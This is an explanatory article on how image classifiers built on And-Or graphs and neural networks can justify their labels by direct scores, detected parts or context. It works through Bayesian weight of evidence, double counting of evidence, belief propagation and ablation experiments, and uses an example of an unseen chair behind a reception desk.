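# Explaining a classifier's output by its score, its parts or its context

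## Three kinds of evidence a classifier can cite

An image classifier is a program that attaches labels such as "person", "chair" or "sitting" to a picture or video. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for such outputs. When a user asks why a label is there, a system can report the score that its detector computed for the label. It can also list parts it found, such as a head and a torso for "person", or point to surroundings that make the label likely. These are direct-score, part-based and contextual explanations. Researchers who work with And-Or graphs, a kind of grammar for pictures, named them alpha, beta and gamma explanations.

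*Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* (Akula, Todorovic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the three kinds of evidence with a video shot at an auditorium. In one frame, two people sit at a reception desk while others walk in. The model labels the two as sitting, and a user asks why. One possible reply is that sitting has a higher detection score than other actions, such as standing. Another is that the poses of their torsos and arms suggest sitting. A third is that the two people are probably on chairs that were visible behind the table at the start of the video but have since dropped out of view.

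All of these could be true at once, but they give the user different things to check. The score is a number inside the model, which the user can only accept or reject. The user can see the torsos and arms in the picture, but the chairs are not in the current frame.

### And-Or graphs and parse graphs

The system behind these replies uses an And-Or graph model to recognise and locate things in the video. After the model has interpreted the scene, a separate explainer, which has no influence on the labels, turns parts of that interpretation into sentences.

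*A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (Zhu and Mumford, 2006) describes the And-Or graph, which is modeled on grammars for language. An And-node splits a thing into its components, so the rule A → BCD means that an A consists of a B, a C and a D. An Or-node lists alternatives, so B → E | F means that a B takes the form of either an E or an F. For example, a car looks different from the front, the side and the back, so an Or-node for "car" has a child for each view. The terminal nodes at the bottom stand for image patches that a program can match against pixels. Side links between nodes record relations such as relative position. The graph also includes probabilities learned from example images, so that common arrangements count for more than rare ones.

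The whole graph covers every scene that the grammar allows. For one particular image, the program makes a choice at each Or-node and keeps only the branches it chose. What remains is a parse graph, the model's reading of that image. The program looks for the most probable one, which by Bayes' rule means weighing two factors:

P(parse graph | image) ∝ P(image | parse graph) × P(parse graph)

The first factor on the right is high when the proposed scene accounts well for the pixels, and the second is high when such scenes are common to begin with.

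Akula and colleagues' parse graph for the reception desk has nodes for the sitting action, the person and a chair. The person's child nodes are the head, torso, left arm and right arm. The chair is a child of the sitting action, which determines which sentences count as gamma explanations.

### Three ways to fill in a node

A program can infer any node of the graph in three ways, which *Evaluating Information Contributions of Bottom-up and Top-Down Processes* (Yang, Wu and Zhu, 2009) calls the α, β and γ channels. *A Numerical Study of the Bottom-Up and Top-Down Inference Processes* (2011) defines them for a node A. The α(A) process detects A directly from image features. The β(A) process computes A from the bottom up by binding its child nodes. The γ(A) process predicts A from the top down, using its parent or parents.

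*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that finds parts of the human body in three ways. The α process finds a right arm from the image features of the arm alone. The β process infers an upper body from a right arm, a torso and a left arm that α has already found. The γ process infers a right leg from the outline of a lower body, which α has also already found. The β process still works when something blocks the view of the rest of the object. The γ process can handle changes of scale, presumably because a leg only a few pixels high has little detail, while the body around it may still be clear.

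The reception-desk system's explainer cites a different kind of evidence for each of three questions. For "why sitting?", it answers that sitting has the highest action score, using only the sitting node. For "why a person?", it cites the visible parts, answering "Because I can see the person's head, torso, left arm and right arm". For "why a chair?", it cites the context, which is the person in the sitting pose.

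These three questions are about different nodes, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. The replies at the start of the example all answer the same question, "why sitting?", but the reply about chairs is not a γ explanation under the formal definition. The chair is a child of sitting, so an inference from chairs to sitting runs upwards, as in the β process. The reply is contextual because it relies on earlier frames.

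*A Numerical Study of the Bottom-Up and Top-Down Inference Processes* describes all three routes as contributing to each node in complementary ways, so an explanation that cites only one may be accurate and still leave out most of what mattered. The routes can also form chains. In an example from *Scene Grammars, Factor Graphs, and Belief Propagation* (2016), the program's only evidence is an eye in the middle of the picture. An eye seldom appears alone, so the program infers a face with high probability, and from the face it infers a nose and a mouth. "There is a nose because there is a face" would be a correct contextual explanation, but it would omit that the face was itself inferred from one eye.

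### The chair that nobody can see

Suppose the user now asks why the model lists a chair. The α process has no chair pixels to use, and the β process has no seat, legs or backrest to bind. That leaves only the γ process, so the explainer cites the person in the sitting pose. In terms of Bayes' rule, the pixels are not evidence for or against a chair behind a table. The model adds the chair to the parse graph because scenes with a sitting person usually contain something to sit on.

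(Akula and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. In their introduction the system found chairs early in the video, while in the gamma example there is no chair to be seen in the video at all. Had chairs appeared earlier, the model would have had direct evidence of them, though out of date. The chair that never appears is the purer case.)

A user told only "there is a chair" and "there is a person" cannot tell that the model detected the person but deduced the chair. The user may assume that a chair detector fired, or that the model has located the chair, when it can have at most a region of plausible places. Worst of all, the user may treat the chair as independent support for the claim that somebody is sitting. If no chair appears in any frame, explaining the sitting by the chair and the chair by the sitting counts one piece of evidence twice. If the person turns out to be kneeling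 or perched on a box, no evidence for the chair remains.

The contextual explanation protects somewhat against this, because it shows that the chair label depends on the pose. It would protect better if it added "and I cannot see the chair itself".

*Lift-the-flap* (Zhang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people can identify a hidden object from its context alone. In each of 573 photographs, covering 80 categories of object, a black box hid one object and everything else was blurred. Online participants clicked between one and eight times, each click sharpening a small circle, and then typed a word for the hidden object. They were right 36.7% of the time after one click and 48.4% after eight. In a laboratory version without the blur, four people who saw the picture for 1.6 seconds reached 56.3%. The neural network that Zhang and colleagues built for the task did nearly as well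 as the online participants, scoring 33.3% after one click and 45.0% after eight. Random guessing would score 1.25%.

So context is very informative but still often points to the wrong object. As one would expect, the network confused knives with spoons, forks and wine glasses, but seldom with skateboards. These figures don't apply to the reception desk, because a sitting pose narrows the options much more than an average street or kitchen does, and "is there a chair?" is an easier question than "which of 80 things is this?". But the same type of error applies there, and the unseen chair may well be a stool or a bench.

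Most published uses of top-down inference are less risky than this, because some visible pixels remain to test the guess. *SeeThrough* (2017) uses statistics about how scenes are usually arranged to find chairs in cluttered rooms, but its chairs are only partly hidden. In Zhu and Mumford's kitchen example, the program detects four rectangles, uses grammar rules about how rectangles line up or nest to predict more, and then checks each prediction against the image. Even so, Zhu and Mumford say that some rectangles "can only be hallucinated" through top-down inference, because other things cover them or the image is too poor, and the chair behind the desk is a similar case.

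### Two senses of context

So far, "context" has mostly meant a parent node in a graph, the narrow sense used in the definition of the γ process. In computer vision generally, the word covers far more. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, sort it into semantic, spatial and scale context. Semantic context suggests that a room with a blackboard is a classroom. Spatial context suggests that someone wearing a stethoscope is a doctor, while someone touched only by the end of it is a patient. Scale context, such as a nearby object of known size, can show whether a silver hoop is a ring or a bracelet. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, further divides spatial context into co-occurrence, two-dimensional relations such as direction and distance, and three-dimensional relations.

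A classifier can also cite how people move over time. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) describes work by Xie and colleagues on surveillance video too coarse to show objects such as vending machines. Their model assumes that people take short paths towards things they need, and it locates the machine from the way people walk, much as an unseen chair can be inferred from someone's posture.

The difference between the senses affects what a user can verify. When a gamma explanation cites a parent node, anyone with access to the parse graph can find that node by name and confirm that the link exists. A background that merely tends to accompany a label has no node, so finding out whether it affected the output takes an experiment.

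Designers can move things from the broad sense into the narrow one by adding nodes. *A Causal And-Or Graph Model for Visibility Fluent Reasoning* (2017) does this for earlier frames. Its graph represents an event, such as getting into a car, as four actions (approach, open the door, enter, close the door) and gives each person a status of visible, occluded or contained. A person who has got into the car stays in the parse graph as "contained". A similar status on the chair node would supply the clause missing from the reception-desk explanation.

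Researchers draw the line between part and context in different places. Tomaszewska and Biecek count rollerblades as a case of semantic context, because viewers can tell from the wheels that the shoes are not ordinary shoes. In an And-Or graph, shoes and wheels would be two children of a rollerblade node, so an explanation that cited them would be part-based.

### Neural networks

Most image classifiers in use are neural networks with no graph of this kind. A network takes in pixels and outputs a score for each class, so a direct-score explanation is always available. The layers between input and output are made of unnamed numbers, so there is no torso node or parent of the chair to cite.

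The usual substitute is a heatmap, which colours the regions of the image that raised or lowered the score. It can highlight an arm or the background, but it does not label either, and it represents relations, such as distance, poorly. Tomaszewska and Biecek trained two standard networks to judge the distance to the nearest vehicle in photographs taken from a car, then applied five popular heatmap methods to correct predictions. One method, LIME, highlighted the nearest vehicle, but nothing in the highlight indicated distance, and a network that tells cars from planes could have produced the same one. The paper's example images show that this problem occurs, but without a failure rate they don't show how often.

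Designers can instead build parts and context into the classifier. A research page titled *visual compositionality* describes a network with And-layers and Or-layers that learns its grammar together with everything else. Tomaszewska and Biecek describe an object detector by Bardool and colleagues with an extra component that extracts contextual cues for each class. Alternatively, designers can add names afterwards with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property, such as "an arm is present", from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information but did not necessarily use it to reach the label.

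Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, complicate this further. They can write a fluent sentence of any of the three kinds, and can describe the position of a torso without having a node labelled "torso".

### Faithfulness, usefulness and over-reliance

An explanation can be judged separately on its faithfulness and its usefulness. It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and useful if it helps a person predict the model's behavior or make correct decisions with it. Both are matters of degree. Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong.

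An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the other. "The score for sitting is highest" is faithful almost by construction, since this kind of classifier chooses the label with the highest score. For the same reason, it gives the user very little information unless the size of the score is a good guide to how often the model is right. The gamma explanation for the unseen chair is also faithful, but a user could still come away believing in a chair that does not exist. A part-based explanation may convince the user without being faithful, because the head and torso may be plainly visible when the model in fact based its label on the desk.

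Testing faithfulness therefore means intervening on the model or its input. An experimenter can block one process in an And-Or graph, or erase the cited region of a neural network's input, and check whether the label changes. Tomaszewska and Biecek describe a network that decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The correct label depended only on a central region, but the training images included some of the surrounding tissue. The experimenters tested the network on images that showed progressively less of that tissue. If accuracy falls as the surroundings shrink, the network was relying on them, regardless of what its explanations cite.

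No experiment of this sort can show that an explanation helps anybody. To show that, researchers need to measure what people do with the explanation. In their 2019 survey, Akula and colleagues asked students to choose the correct explanation for each question and treated the choices as preferences, so the survey did not establish whether any of the explanations would help a person predict the model. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) uses both kinds of evidence to assess attention, the weights that some networks place on different parts of their input. It cites earlier tests by Jain and Wallace on text tasks as evidence that attention is not faithful, then reports its own experiments on human trust, which attention-based explanations did not improve and other kinds did.

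More trust is good only if people trust the machine in the cases it gets right. In the X-ToM trial, Akula and colleagues therefore measured two kinds of trust. Justified positive trust is the share of the machine's successes that the person predicted, and justified negative trust is the share of its failures that the person predicted. If a machine is right on 80 images out of 100 and a user expects it to be right every time, the user has justified positive trust of 100% and justified negative trust of zero. Low justified negative trust is close to over-reliance, though predicting that a machine will fail is not quite the same as rejecting its answer.

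To detect over-reliance, a study needs cases where the model is wrong and a comparison group that sees the same outputs without the explanation. For the reception desk, researchers would show both groups some frames where the person behind the table is sitting on a chair and others where the person is kneeling, then count how many users in each group accept "there is a chair" for both kinds of frame.

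## How the three kinds of evidence combine, worked in numbers

A model can have a score, parts and surroundings as evidence about the same label, and they may disagree. To judge an explanation that cites only one of them, it helps to know how strong each piece of evidence was. Probability theory has a standard way to calculate this, most of which is older than computer vision.

### Odds and weight of evidence

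The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1/3 gives odds of 1/2, and a probability of 9/10 gives odds of 9. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false). The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1.

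*Weight of Evidence* (Good, 1985) uses the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six multiplies the odds of loading by 2. Any other number multiplies them by 4/5. Good calls the logarithm of each factor the weight of evidence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights for and against a claim can be added, with weights against it counted as negative. Alan Turing, who worked with Good on codebreaking during the Second World War, measured these weights in bans. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so a factor of 10 is exactly 10 decibans and a factor of 2 is about 3. Good thought that one deciban was about the smallest difference that human judgment can notice.

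The weight of evidence does not depend on how probable the claim was beforehand, so strong evidence can still leave an unlikely claim unlikely. The starting odds are often hard to choose. In Good's legal example, the initial probability of guilt is much smaller if the accused is a random person in the world than if the accused lives in the village where the crime happened. A classifier's designer has the same difficulty with "sitting". The designer could use the base rate for all people in all videos or only for people behind reception desks, and the second choice puts some of the context into the prior.

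### Support from above and support from below

Pearl (1982), in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, extended Bayes' rule from one claim to a whole tree of linked claims. Every node has a belief, which is a probability for each of its possible states. For a node B,

belief in B ∝ P(data below B | B) × P(B | data above B)

The first factor measures how well each state of B explains the evidence below it. The second is the probability of each state of B given the rest of the tree. Pearl points out that the second factor serves as a prior, so only the top node needs its own.

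Pearl's rule fits And-Or graphs well, though he was not writing about them. A node's children are its parts, so part-based evidence enters through the first factor. Its parent is its context in the narrow sense, so contextual evidence enters through the second, as an adjustment to the prior. Direct evidence needs one more factor. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, treat an observation of the node itself as a message that the node sends to itself, and multiply it with the messages from the children. The product then has one factor for each kind of evidence.

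### A worked example

Suppose that the model is looking at one person near the reception desk. All the numbers here are invented.

In videos of this kind, one person in five is sitting, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The sitting detector gives a score in a range that includes 60% of sitting people and 20% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 3. The torso and arms are in a pose that 40% of sitting people and 10% of others adopt, a ratio of 4. But the person is right beside a doorway with people walking through it, which is true of 15% of sitting people and 30% of others, a ratio of 1/2.

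| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | −6.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Direct score | 3 | +4.8 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Parts | 4 | +6.0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Context | 1/2 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

Pearl's rule groups these numbers into the support from above, which is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the support from the node and its parts, which is 3 × 4 = 12. Their product is again 1.5. If the model applies a label whenever the label's probability exceeds 0.5, it labels the person as sitting.

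Now the user asks why and gets the answer "because of the pose of the torso and arms". This is true, and the pose is the strongest item in the table. But the parts only just cancel the low prior, and by themselves they would leave the model at 0.50. A user who started at even odds and applied the ratio of 4 would arrive at odds of 4 to 1, or 0.80. The user would also not know that the surroundings count against sitting, although the user could easily look at the doorway.

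Counter-evidence can also come from another possible cause of the same effect, which is neither a part nor a parent. *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) gives the example of Mr. Holmes, whose neighbor phones to report that his burglar alarm is sounding. Driving home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, and an earlier earthquake had set off the alarm. Burglary becomes less likely because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm, even though it is neither a cause nor an effect of burglary.

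Something similar could happen at the desk. A head low in the picture suggests sitting, but it is much weaker evidence if the person is known to be a small child. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, lists all the nodes that matter directly to a given node: its parents, its children, and its children's other parents. Once all their states are known, nothing else in the network can change the belief about that node. Direct-score, part-based and contextual explanations have no obvious place for the children's other parents, so even a user who gets all three might not learn about the person's height.

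### Explanations that show the weights

An obvious remedy is to show the user the whole table. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) designed explanations of roughly this form for classifiers in general. Their procedure divides the input into groups of features, such as related symptoms or patches of an image. It then splits the possible labels into a set to keep and a set to rule out. For each split, it shows the prior log odds of the first set against the second, the weight of each feature group and the total. It repeats this on the labels it kept until only the predicted label remains. In their medical example, the first step explains why the model favors viral diseases over bacterial ones, and the second explains why it favors flu over other viral diseases.

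An explanation of this kind can include evidence against the label. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, applied the method to a model that classifies breast tumours. In one case the prior odds, the radius and the area all counted slightly against malignancy, but concavity and compactness counted so strongly for it that the model predicted a malignant tumour. A doctor who heard only about concavity and compactness would have had no reason to suspect that there was any evidence against malignancy.

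Most explanation methods explain the final probability, which mixes the prior with the evidence. Keeping them separate should help people avoid the base rate fallacy, the tendency to ignore how common something is to begin with, but whether it does is less clear. In the 2021 paper, ten machine-learning practitioners completed a tutorial and then used the tool to explain a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Seven of them struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring them or using them wrongly. They still managed to answer later questions for which the priors mattered, possibly because the tool displayed the class probabilities anyway. Two participants gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative feature value. Ten people are too few for statistics, but the general public would probably find priors even harder than these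 professionals did.

### Counting the same pixels twice

Multiplying 3 by 4 to get 12 in the example is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among people who are sitting and among people who are not, a condition that Good states for adding weights. That assumption is doubtful here because the sitting detector and the detectors for torso and arms use the same region of the same picture. An odd shadow or a bulky coat that causes an error in one may well cause errors in the others.

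Suppose that, because of this overlap, the direct score and the parts have a combined ratio of 5. The odds are then 1/4 × 5 × 1/2 = 0.625, which is a probability of 0.38, so the model should not have output "sitting". The picture is the same, and each ratio is still correct on its own. In this example, the combined ratio must exceed 8 to justify the label.

Ben-Bassat (2013), in *Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models*, describes a human version of this. In some military intelligence work, medium-level officers report only their summarized assessments upward, without the observations behind them. A direct score resembles such an assessment. If a commander receives the assessment and later the original sightings, he may count them as two separate reasons, even though the assessment was based on the sightings. Ben-Bassat recommends checking for dependencies before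 combining findings, to prevent "artificial compounding of redundant information". He adds that the opposite error is also possible, since some findings are worth more together than the sum of their separate weights.

The problem can arise even when the pieces of evidence come from different pixels. Pearl's 1982 paper notes that evidence is usually not independent given only that a hypothesis is false. Suppose that half of the people who are not sitting are standing and half are kneeling. A low head and a bent knee each appear in 80% of sitting people and 80% of kneeling people, and never in standing people. Within each posture, the two signs are independent. Each sign alone has a ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, so multiplying gives 4. But both signs appear together in 64% of sitting people and 32% of the rest, so the correct ratio is 2. Once the low head has ruled out standing, the bent knee adds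 nothing, because it is equally common in sitting and kneeling people. Pearl's solution is to give the node one state for each posture instead of just "sitting" and "not sitting".

Overlap also makes it unclear how much credit each item deserves. Suppose the direct score and the parts are jointly worth 5. If a program counts the direct score first, at its full 3, the parts get 5/3. If it counts the parts first, at their full 4, the direct score gets 5/4. Both are correct accounts of the same decision, but the parts are the weaker evidence in the first and by far the stronger in the second. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order can affect the weights, and suggest using known independencies to choose it, or otherwise ordering the items at random or by the size of their weights.

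When the joint probabilities they need are not available, they treat the feature groups as independent given the label, which is the same shortcut that produced 12. They tested how accurately their method estimates the weights and found that accuracy improves with more samples. But, as they acknowledge, the classifier in that test also treated its features as independent, so the test could not reveal any error from overlap.

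### Evidence whose removal changes nothing

Suppose another program takes the highest of the three confidences instead of multiplying them, and applies the label if the result is above 0.5. The confidences are 0.9 from the direct score, 0.85 from the parts and 0.3 from the context. The program's output is 0.9, and "because the direct score was 0.9" is a fully faithful explanation.

Yet without the direct detector, the output would have been 0.85 and the label would have been the same. A user would therefore be wrong to conclude that the label depends on the direct score, and an experimenter who removed that score and saw no change in the label would be wrong to conclude that the explanation was false.

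The confusion comes from two meanings of "because". Evidence is sufficient if the label would stay the same with that evidence alone, and necessary if the label would change without it. Under the rule of the highest confidence, the direct score and the parts are each sufficient, and neither is necessary. In the multiplying example, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. The probability falls from 0.60 to 0.33 without the direct score and to 0.27 without the parts, and neither alone takes it above 0.5. Removing the context raises the probability to 0.75 because the context is evidence against the label.

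Many real causes lie between these cases. Pearl's 1986 paper describes the noisy-OR gate, in which any one of several factors is likely to trigger the effect. If we treat the three confidences as each factor's chance of triggering the label, the label is absent only when all three fail to trigger it, so its probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.7, or about 0.99. Without the direct score, it is still about 0.90. An experimenter would see this small effect only by recording the probability, because the label stays the same.

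In these sums, removing an item means leaving its evidence out, which is the same as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. Painting a grey box over the torso can have a different effect, because the torso detector may then output "no torso", which is evidence against a person being present.

### A chair for the sitting and a sitter for the chair

The chair that nobody can see can mislead us in another way. Suppose a chair is beside 90% of sitting people and 30% of others. If the probability of sitting is 0.60, the probability of a chair is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. So far, this is a reasonable guess about the hidden chair.

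A poorly designed program might now treat the chair as an observed fact. Chairs are three times as common beside sitting people, so the odds of sitting would rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.82. The higher probability of sitting would then raise the probability of a chair to 0.79. Both labels would look much more certain, although the image has provided no new evidence for either. If the explainer cites the chair as evidence of sitting and sitting as evidence of the chair, its reasoning is circular, even though each explanation sounds reasonable on its own.

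Pearl worried about this in 1982. If belief in a hypothesis raises the expectation of some evidence, and the expected evidence then raises belief in the hypothesis, the two could push each other up forever. His solution is to keep the support from above separate from the support from below. The message that goes up from the chair to sitting contains only what the program has observed at the chair or below it. If the chair is hidden, the program has observed nothing there, so the ratio is 1 and sitting stays at 0.60. Before sending the belief in sitting back down to the chair, the program divides out the chair's own contribution. In a tree, this is enough to give the correct probabilities, and each new piece of evidence spreads through the whole tree in a single pass. Kim and Pearl kept the same separation when they extended the method to nodes with several parents. They warn that without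 it, a node might draw support from "purely mental" constructs.

A chair that was visible at the start of the video is a different matter, because it has pixels of its own. Say that those early frames are eight times as probable if there is a chair behind the desk now as if there is none, allowing for the chance that somebody moved it. The message up to sitting then has a ratio of

(8 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / (8 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) ≈ 2.35

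and the probability of sitting rises from 0.60 to 0.78. This is a real gain, since the evidence comes from frames that played no part in judging the person's pose. It can never be worth more than a factor of 3, however clear the view of the chair, because people also stand next to chairs. For the chair's own probability, the program divides the 2.35 back out of the belief in sitting, recovers the expectation of 0.66, and combines it with the sighting to reach 0.94.

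"Because there is a chair" can therefore contribute a factor of 2.35 or nothing, depending on whether the chair was in the model's input.

### Why loops bring the problem back

The method relies on having only one path between any two nodes, and the side links in an And-Or graph often break this condition. If the graph links the chair to the person as well as to the sitting action, then sitting, person and chair form a loop. The chair's message can then also reach sitting through the person, as if it were evidence about the person. Dividing out the message on one link does not remove the copy that arrived through the other. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) explains that loops violate the independence statements that message passing needs.

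Many programs pass the messages anyway, which may give a good approximation. This is called loopy belief propagation. *Scene Grammars, Factor Graphs, and Belief Propagation* uses it for faces and face parts, because a node in its scenes can have several parents and can even be its own distant ancestor. Pearl had warned that the messages might circulate indefinitely or settle on the wrong probabilities.

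Murphy and colleagues compared the approximate answers with exact ones on four networks. One was a layered pyramid of a type common in image analysis, with observations only in the bottom layer. Its beliefs settled after about ten rounds on average and were close to the correct ones. The method did similarly well on an artificial medical network and a network for monitoring patients in intensive care. The fourth was a real diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, and the method failed on all four of its test cases. The probability of nearly every disease kept jumping between two quite different values. Averaging the two did not help, because the correct probability was usually not midway between them.

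Low priors seem to have been part of the cause. The diseases in that network had priors of around 1 in 1,000, and when Murphy and colleagues replaced these with random numbers between 0 and 1, the beliefs settled and were accurate. This is slightly worrying for pictures, because any particular object is also rare at any particular spot. But the scene-grammar paper reports good results for face detection with the same method, so the failure is not inevitable.

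The program can also handle loops exactly by merging nodes until the graph is a tree again. The person and the chair would become one node with a state for every combination of the two. Computing time grows quickly with the number of nodes merged. Explanations would also be worse, because the merged node sends a single message to sitting, and the program would need another rule to decide how much of it to credit to the chair.

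### What the arithmetic cannot settle

These calculations describe how a program should combine evidence, or how it does so if somebody built it that way. They don't show that any particular neural network works like this. A network that labels people as sitting doesn't store the numbers 3, 4 and 1/2 anywhere, and many different internal procedures could produce the same score.

Weight-of-evidence explanations of such networks have this problem too. In the 2019 paper, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explained a network that recognises handwritten digits by dividing each image into patches of 7 by 7 pixels. The network does not compute how probable a patch is for a given digit, so they trained a second model to estimate it. The result was sensible. For one image, the patches that favored a 9 or a 4 over a 3 or a 7 were in places where a 3 or a 7 would look different. But the weights came from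 the second model. They show which patches go together with which answers, and the network may have reached its answers in another way. According to the 2021 paper, the method is also of limited use for images for now, because the necessary probabilities are so hard to estimate.

The program that multiplies and the program that takes the highest confidence both label the person at the desk as sitting, and an explanation of either label could include the direct score as a reason. Telling the programs apart requires switching that score off. The first program then drops to 0.33 and no longer applies the label, while the second stays at 0.85 and still applies it.

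## Experiments that switch off one source of evidence at a time

An And-Or graph program computes direct, part-based and contextual evidence in separate processes, so researchers can block some of them and measure how well the others perform. Yang and colleagues did this in 2009 to improve object recognition, ten years before Akula and colleagues used the processes to generate explanations. The 2009 experiments also help to show which kind of evidence is worth citing in an explanation.

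### Each process on its own

Yang and colleagues trained each of the three processes with the other two blocked and measured how much it contributed to recognition. They tested simple shapes (edges, bars, and the junctions where edges meet), faces and cars. *A Numerical Study of the Bottom-Up and Top-Down Inference Processes* used the same method on junctions, rectangles and human faces, and measured each process's discriminative power, meaning how well it separates images of the target from other images.

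Experimenters block one node at a time. If they block direct detection of a face, they must leave the detectors for its parts on, or the part-based process will have nothing to bind.

Both studies also compared the program with people, which helps explain why a process is weak. The program may be bad at finding noses, or a small patch of nose may not contain enough information for anyone to recognise it. If people also fail when they see only the patch, the second explanation is more likely.

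The best process depended on the object. Direct detection worked better for a whole face than for the parts of a face. For junctions and rectangles, binding the parts worked much better than direct detection. This makes sense, since a face has a distinctive overall pattern, while a rectangle is defined by its four sides and can have anything inside it. How well each process worked also depended on scale and occlusion (something blocking the view).

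An explainer that always cites parts will sometimes cite the program's weakest evidence. For a clearly visible face, the strongest evidence may be the direct score, but if the person puts on a scarf, it may become the eyes and forehead. For a rectangle, the explainer would do better to cite the sides, and for a blurry nose, the surrounding face.

### What combining them adds

*A Numerical Study* also found that combining all three processes improved performance, as measured by receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. A detector scores each image patch and counts it as a face if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the real faces but also accepts more non-faces. An ROC curve plots the share of real faces found against the share of non-faces accepted, for every possible threshold. For example, if the direct process found 70% of faces and the combination found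 85% when each accepted 5% of non-faces, the combination's curve would be higher at that point.

The curve summarizes many images, so a higher one doesn't mean that every process helped on every image. Context could correct the classifier's output for ten hidden faces, make it wrong for three clear ones and still raise the curve. An explanation of one of those three outputs would be misleading if it cited context as a reason to trust the label.

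A process's performance alone also doesn't show what it adds to the others. *Context, Computation, and Optimal ROC Performance in Hierarchical Models* (Chang, Jin and colleagues, 2010) mentions a degraded letter that nobody could read by itself but that still helps people read a familiar word. Suppose that the middle letter of "c_t" is a smudge that could be an "a" or an "e". The smudge doesn't identify the letter, and neither does the word, which could be "cat", "cot" or "cut". Together they leave only "cat". An experimenter who tested the smudge and the word separately would see both fail and might conclude that neither was worth citing in an explanation.

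*Scene Grammars, Factor Graphs, and Belief Propagation* describes a similar case, in which the program receives two eyes and has to infer the rest. Because faces are rare, the program gives a higher probability to a single face in the middle that accounts for both eyes than to two different faces. One eye would leave more doubt about the position of the face, because it could be a left eye or a right eye.

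By contrast, two processes that rely on the same pixels may each do well alone and add very little to each other.

### Choosing which evidence to collect

Yao, Yang and Wu, in *Image Parsing with Stochastic Grammar*, used measurements of this kind to decide which process a program should run next. They trained the three processes individually and measured how much information each contributed. When the program reads a new image, it chooses steps that minimize conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains once a result is known.

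For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all patches contain a face, so the program starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A direct detector that is right 90% of the time, for faces and non-faces alike, leaves 0.47 bits. A part-based process that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits, so the program should run the direct detector first. Now suppose that everyone is wearing a scarf, which lowers the direct detector's accuracy to 60% and the part-based process's to 75%. The direct detector then leaves 0.97 bits and the part-based process leaves 0.81, so the program should run the part-based process first. An explainer could use the same calculation to choose what to cite first, although its choice would be based on what usually works for that type of image.

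*Cost-Sensitive Top-down/Bottom-up Inference for Multiscale Activity Recognition* (Amer, Xie and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea from faces to videos of a university courtyard. Its And-Or graph has group activities such as standing in a line at the top, the actions of individual people in the middle, and objects and body parts at the bottom. When a user asks the program to find an activity, it first runs the detector for that activity, then moves step by step to parents or children in the graph. At each step, it has a 75% chance of taking the move estimated from training to be the most useful; otherwise it picks an allowed move at random. It stops when it runs out of steps, or earlier if its interpretation of the scene is probable enough.

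A program like this may never run the contextual process for a given label. If its explanation doesn't mention context, the user can't tell whether the surroundings were uninformative or the program didn't check them. Because some moves are random, two runs on the same video could produce the same label from different evidence. To explain its labels accurately, the program would need to record which processes ran.

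In the formula that this program maximizes, contextual evidence depends on both the detector's confidence in the parent and how well the child fits the parent in position, orientation and scale. The explanation "She is standing because she is in the food line" could therefore be weak because the detector has low confidence in the line or because she is facing the wrong way for someone in it. To check the explanation, a user needs to know which reason applies.

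Direct detection in this system is also partly indirect. The detector for group activities counts the people around a given person and records their poses, locations and speeds, so its score for "standing in a line" already includes information about the people who make up the line. The program looks for actions and objects only near people it has detected, so a failure of the person detector would disable much of the direct, part-based and contextual evidence at once.

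*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Scheduling Activity Recognition*, by Amer, Todorovic and colleagues, later added a fourth process, which tracks activities from earlier parts of the video. A chair that was visible at the start but has since left the frame would be evidence of this sort. Their system therefore separates an object's current surroundings from what appeared earlier in the video, which a contextual explanation can mix together.

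This version has 32 detectors. For each type of query, it learns a sequence of steps in advance and follows it whatever the results. Amer and colleagues report that it ran about a hundred times faster than the full procedure without losing accuracy. In effect, they switched off most of the evidence and found that, on average, they didn't need it. A skipped detector could still have corrected a mistake on a particular video, even if it rarely matters.

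### A neural network with a dial for context

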